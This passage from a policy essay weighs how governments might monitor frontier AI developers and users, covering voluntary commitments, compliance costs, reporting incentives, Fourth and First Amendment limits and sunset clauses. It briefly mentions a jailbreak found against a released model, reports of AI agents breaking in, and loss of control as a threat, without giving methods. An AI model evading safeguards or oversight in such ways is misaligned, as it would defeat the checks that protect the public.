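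The agreement is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* says the agreement leaves room for later legislation. Because the promises are public, unlike the framework, customers and journalists can at least ask whether a company has hired its auditor.

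In *Cato's Londoño*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that the White House had not explained what its testing framework was meant to achieve. A test needs a purpose before anyone can say whether a model has passed. Londoño was more positive about the companies' agreement. In October, he called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but cautioned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

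Self-regulation can start at once and doesn't give officials a power they might abuse, which are real advantages after the events of June. But the companies that signed the agreement compete with each other, and one that falls behind will be tempted to choose a lenient auditor or release a model before the audit is finished. The agreement gives the government no legal way to stop it from doing either.

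Microsoft, which was not among the six signatories, wants binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for legislation that sets out increasingly strong measures in advance. Officials would first require more information, tests, safeguards or conditions on a model's use. Where necessary, they could then restrict access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. Microsoft develops AI models itself and may gain from rules that slow its rivals, but the proposal would also bind Microsoft if it built a frontier model.

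Mandatory testing alone would probably not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test its safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. Amazon's researchers still found a technique that alarmed officials three days after the release. Testers will keep missing problems, so a law also has to set out what happens when somebody finds one later.

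Microsoft's graduated powers would help more. Officials could have ordered Anthropic on 12 June to test the jailbreak against other models and report within days, then used the results to decide whether they needed to do anything else. Self-regulation would have left that decision to Anthropic. The company appears to have been right this time, but self-regulation would also leave the decision to a company that was wrong.

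Graduated powers could still be abused if officials could use the strongest one immediately without giving reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A law could, for example, make an emergency restriction expire after seven days unless a judge who had seen the classified evidence extended it. This would let officials act the same evening and keep the details of an attack secret. Under such a law, they would have had to justify the restriction on Fable 5 to a judge by 19 June.

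## What are the costs and legal limits of monitoring AI?

Monitoring does less damage than suddenly forcing a model off the market, but it can last for decades. It can also hurt developers, their customers and sometimes the public, even if the danger it is meant to reveal is real.

### Staff time, small companies and leaks

The most obvious cost is staff time, but good figures for frontier developers are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. The estimate was for products such as hiring software, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

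Suppose a developer needs 20 people to test its models and write reports, at $400,000 each a year. That $8 million would be 0.08% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, 1.6% for one with $500 million and 16% for one with $50 million. California, New York and Illinois could reduce the burden by agreeing to accept the same report.

These percentages also show how monitoring could help large companies. The legal scholar Nita Farahany recounts an argument that some calls for regulation might protect profitable business models instead of the public. For example, rules against open-weight models could help companies that sell access to closed ones. Critics of such rules can have commercial interests too. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 against "premature restrictions"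 on open models. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, so it benefits from having many developers. But the letter was about restrictions, which can put a small company out of business more easily than a reporting duty can.

The usual safeguard is to exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as the American laws do with their $500 million revenue threshold. A small company can still build a dangerous model, so it should at least have to register the model and report serious incidents.

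Monitoring also creates files that criminals and foreign governments would want. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security plans from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they took anything, but it had to warn the plants that outsiders might have seen their weak points. An AI regulator's files could include working jailbreaks, unfixed software flaws and details of how a company protects its weights.

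Officials often don't need these details. A developer could report that its model found a serious flaw in a widely used program and let an inspector read the method on a computer at the company's office. The law would have to forbid the company from altering or deleting its copy. A written promise to keep trade secrets confidential has some legal force. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets that a statute had promised to protect.

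### How a monitoring power grows

A power that officials use rarely at first can become routine. Police can use a geofence warrant to make a technology company identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Some of that growth was probably useful, since the warrants helped police solve crimes, but a legislator considering the power in 2016 would have had little idea how often police would come to use it.

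Business regulation can also become a way to collect information about customers. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes how regulators of taxis and housing began obtaining large amounts of data about individuals from companies such as Uber and Airbnb. An AI regulator that began by asking for test results could similarly go on to ask who uses the model and for what.

A government may also change what counts as a risk. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* cites China, where mandatory risk assessments check whether models comply with "core socialist values" and can force developers to censor legitimate speech. The brief applies a test from international human rights law that requires a restriction on expression to have a clear and public legal basis, serve a legitimate purpose and be the least intrusive way to achieve it. A secret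 framework like the federal one of 2026 would have trouble meeting the first condition.

A monitoring law should therefore list the dangers it covers and forbid officials from using the information for anything else. The list will sometimes be too short, as California's list of reportable incidents seems to be. The legislature can add new dangers when it sees evidence of them. This is slower than letting the agency add them, but the public can see it happen.

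### Why a company might not look

If a law requires companies to report only the problems they find, some may choose to detect fewer of them. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, compares this with the reporting of child sexual abuse material. Meta reports what it finds on public Facebook feeds, but it can't detect such material in WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. People have good reasons to want encryption, and Meta did not necessarily adopt it to avoid reporting, so the example shows only that a reporting duty has no effect on material a company can't see.

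An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on software that watches its AI agents, with a 20% chance of discovering an incident. Reporting the incident would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Buying the software therefore costs $5 million on average. If the developer doesn't buy it, there is a 5% chance that an outsider discovers the incident, with the same $20 million loss, so not looking costs only $1 million on average. (This leaves out whatever the company would gain by fixing the problem.)

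The law can reverse this by treating promptly reported incidents more leniently than those that outsiders discover. If protection from some lawsuits cuts the cost of a prompt report to $2 million, and a fine raises the cost of an incident that outsiders discover to $60 million, looking costs $1.4 million on average, compared with $3 million for not looking. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

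A more direct safeguard is to require certain tests whether or not the company suspects a problem, as the European Code of Practice does for four named risks. Independent testers could then repeat a few of the tests to check that the company made a serious attempt. This works for a company's own models, but requiring similar checks of users' conversations is legally much riskier.

### Junkyards, hotels and AI laboratories

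The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Officials normally need a warrant or the owner's consent, but "closely regulated" industries are an exception.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied this exception to a Brooklyn junkyard. In 1982 five police officers arrived to inspect it under a state law on businesses that take cars apart. The owner, Joseph Burger, had neither the required licence nor a record of his stock. The officers copied down identification numbers, checked them on a police computer and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The Court upheld the inspection. It held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

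- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law limits inspections in time, place and scope, and tells owners to expect them, so that it does the job of a warrant.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the exception for closely regulated industries to hotels. A city ordinance let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. In 45 years, the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that running a hotel, unlike those businesses, did not inherently pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The owner therefore had to have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing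 it.

Lower courts consider several factors when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists some of them in its summary of *Johnson v. Smith*, a challenge to Kansas's inspections of a dog kennel. The comparison below applies these factors to an AI developer in late 2026.

| Factor | AI developer |
|---|---|
| History of warrantless inspections | None |
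| Extent of regulation | Reports and safety plans, but no licence to operate |
| Similar laws elsewhere | Three states have reporting laws, but none allows surprise inspections |
| Threat to the public | Known for hacking, potential for biological weapons and permanent loss of control |

A developer would probably not count as closely regulated today. The last factor is the government's best argument, since a frontier model can plausibly do more damage than a junkyard, but the other three favour the developer. In *Burger* the Court accepted a fairly new industry as closely regulated, partly because car junkyards were a branch of the older, closely regulated trade in scrap and second-hand goods, whereas AI is a branch of the software industry, which has no history of close regulation.

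The law is also unsettled. In the Kansas case, the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the question of whether even a licensed kennel was closely regulated back to the trial court. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* criticizes lower courts for extending the exception well beyond the Supreme Court's few industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* makes a similar objection to a recent decision. Both groups are advocates, but if they are right about the trend, an AI developer can't count on winning in court.

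Continuous monitoring may be harder to defend than an inspection. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief in a case about electronic tracking of Maine lobster boats, argues that *Burger* allows inspections but not surveillance. On that view, an inspector might be able to spend a day reading a developer's safety records, but the government would need a different justification to receive a permanent feed of everything the developer's AI agents do.

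These limits would not prevent most monitoring. *Patel* did not disturb the duty to keep a guest register, and the Court suggested that police could demand the register with an administrative subpoena. This is usually a simple form that an official can issue without evidence of a violation, and the business can challenge it before facing a penalty. If officials fear that a company will destroy records, they can get a warrant without warning the company. In a 1978 case about workplace safety, the Court held that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that a neutral inspection plan had selected the business. An AI law with subpoenas and a published inspection plan could therefore allow thorough inspections without relying on the exception or on evidence against a particular developer.

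### Required reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Courts are much less tolerant of rules that require a company to express an opinion on a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

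Requiring a developer to report its training compute, its test scores and any break-in by its AI agents is therefore fairly safe legally, but requiring it to publish its views on whether its model is politically fair is not. Requiring safety plans is somewhere in between. A developer that thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense could complain that SB 53 makes it discuss the risk as if it were real. California could reply that the law only requires the company to describe its own conduct and lets it choose the content. Confidential reports to a regulator would probably raise fewer problems than public ones, because the company wouldn't have to tell its customers anything.

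Some developers publish documents describing the values they want their models to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of these documents raises First Amendment problems. Requiring a company to publish the document it already uses would be easier to defend than telling it what to write.

### Are model weights speech?

If a model's weights are speech, a law that restricts their release restricts publishing. The main precedent, though not a binding one, is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A trial court agreed with the academic that the program was a form of expression. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the appeals court did not extend this finding to object code, the version of a program that instructs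 a machine and that people don't normally read.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. This is plausible because a programmer can learn from reading an algorithm but not much from reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights. However, researchers study weights to find out how a model works, so publishing them can contribute to scientific discussion.

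Others expect courts to protect AI more strongly. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so restrictions on them should have to pass the courts' strictest test. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not persuaded that a language model's words are speech. By contrast, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objections to SB 1047 "quite weak", although its writers disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea.

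Whether model weights are protected speech matters much more for restriction than for monitoring. A developer that has to register a model and report its tests can still publish the weights the same day. A rule that requires a licence first may be a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it is published. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive a court challenge if it gave developers enough procedural protection. They expect secrecy rules for AI research to face a harder test, requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system even though the legal status of weights is unclear. Short deadlines and quick access to a judge would be sensible even if weights are not protected speech, given what happened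 with Fable 5.

### Watching the users

Monitoring users raises a different problem, because the information belongs to people under no suspicion. Suppose 700 million people use AI systems in a week and one in a million of them is planning a serious attack. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 attackers and about 700,000 innocent people. About one in 1,100 flagged people would be an attacker, and someone would have to read the flagged users' conversations to identify them.

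The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of customers and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), and de Mello Barreto identifies three reasons: the government could not get the records directly without legal process, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. An AI law on this model would make companies keep records of a few dangerous patterns, such as repeated attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and make officials go through a legal process to see them.

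The second system is the reporting of child sexual abuse material. Online services must report what they detect but have no duty to search for it. Appeals courts have upheld this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A company that scans its users' messages for its own reasons is not conducting a government search. If the law required the scanning, a court might decide that the company was acting for the government. A duty to search is the best remedy for companies that don't look, but applying it to users' conversations could make the system unconstitutional.

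Bank records are also less personal than conversations. A cheque to a clinic reveals that someone paid the clinic, while a chatbot conversation may reveal the diagnosis, the person's fears and whom they haven't told. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, including a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this doctrine to records of where a phone had been. De Mello Barreto identifies three factors in the decision: how revealing the information is, how comprehensive it is, and whether people can avoid handing it over.

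In 2025 de Mello Barreto thought the third factor was the weakest for AI, because people choose to type their questions. *Chatrie*, which the Court decided in June 2026, weakens that objection. Google's users had agreed to turn on the location service, but the Court held that they did not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. It also compared the location records to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat history resembles a journal more closely than a list of locations does.

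*Chatrie* still doesn't settle whether chatbot histories are private. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, point out that the case is about location. They think a stronger precedent for chat histories is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which an appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written shortly before *Chatrie*, found no federal ruling on the question.

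Investigators are already asking for chat histories. The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation case in which a suspect told an undercover officer about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Officials got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed this prompt, which was so odd that it probably pointed to one person. But a warrant for everyone who had asked about a common poison would expose students, novelists and worried parents.

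De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for a monitoring law:

- Automated systems would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Companies would not send the government conversations that had not been flagged.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use it to investigate lesser crimes.
- An independent board would check for growth in the system, and users could sue over improper access.

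The ban on other uses would be hard to keep. If a filter for biological weapons turned up signs of a murder, many people would want the police to see that evidence. But without the ban, officials would have a reason to make the filter broader than its stated purpose required.

Heavy monitoring could also push people towards systems that nobody can monitor. Google has moved users' location histories onto their devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. AI companies could similarly offer models that run on a laptop, and anyone planning an attack can already download an open-weight model. User monitoring would then catch mostly careless criminals, while everyone else lost some privacy. The case for monitoring users is therefore much weaker than the case for testing models and reporting incidents.

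### When should monitoring stop?

Monitoring laws rarely end by themselves. The agency that runs the system has staff who believe in it, and large companies that have paid to comply may not mind if their smaller rivals have to do the same. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep the law must then win a new vote, but renewal can become routine. In 2001 Congress gave the FBI a broad power to demand business records, set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing the power in one form or another and let it lapse only in 2020.

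A sunset clause can also end a useful law by accident, if legislators are deadlocked over something else. It therefore best suits the most intrusive powers, such as any collection of users' data, which could reasonably expire after two or three years. For registration and incident reports, a scheduled review is enough. Someone outside the agency should conduct it, and the agency should have to publish how many reports it received, what it did about them and what they cost.

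A few years without an incident are not enough evidence to stop monitoring, just as nine completed missions were weak evidence that *Challenger* was safe. Tests that could have found the danger but did not would be stronger evidence. Experiments of this kind on weakened bacteria led the NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA. For biological weapons, the evidence might be several large trials in which neither novices nor trained biologists did meaningfully better with the newest models than without them, even when the models had no safeguards.

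Monitoring can also become pointless while the danger is still real. If anyone can download a model with a certain hacking ability, officials gain little from checking whether a closed model has it too, and would do better to spend the money on fixing software. If officials have read five years of reports without ordering a fix, delaying a release or warning anyone, the reports may not be worth their cost by the break-even formula, unless there is evidence that having to write them makes companies behave better.

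Governments can reduce monitoring in stages, first dropping tests for a danger that good evidence has ruled out, then exempting models well below the frontier, and then auditing less often. Incident reporting should go last, because it takes little work when there are no incidents and would show whether the earlier steps were a mistake. The law should allow officials to bring back a dropped test quickly if a new model shows the ability it tested for.

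An agency may still hold the files it collected under a monitoring law after that law expires. A hacker could steal a developer's security plans or its users' conversations ten years later, when the agency no longer needs them, so the law should set a date for deleting them.
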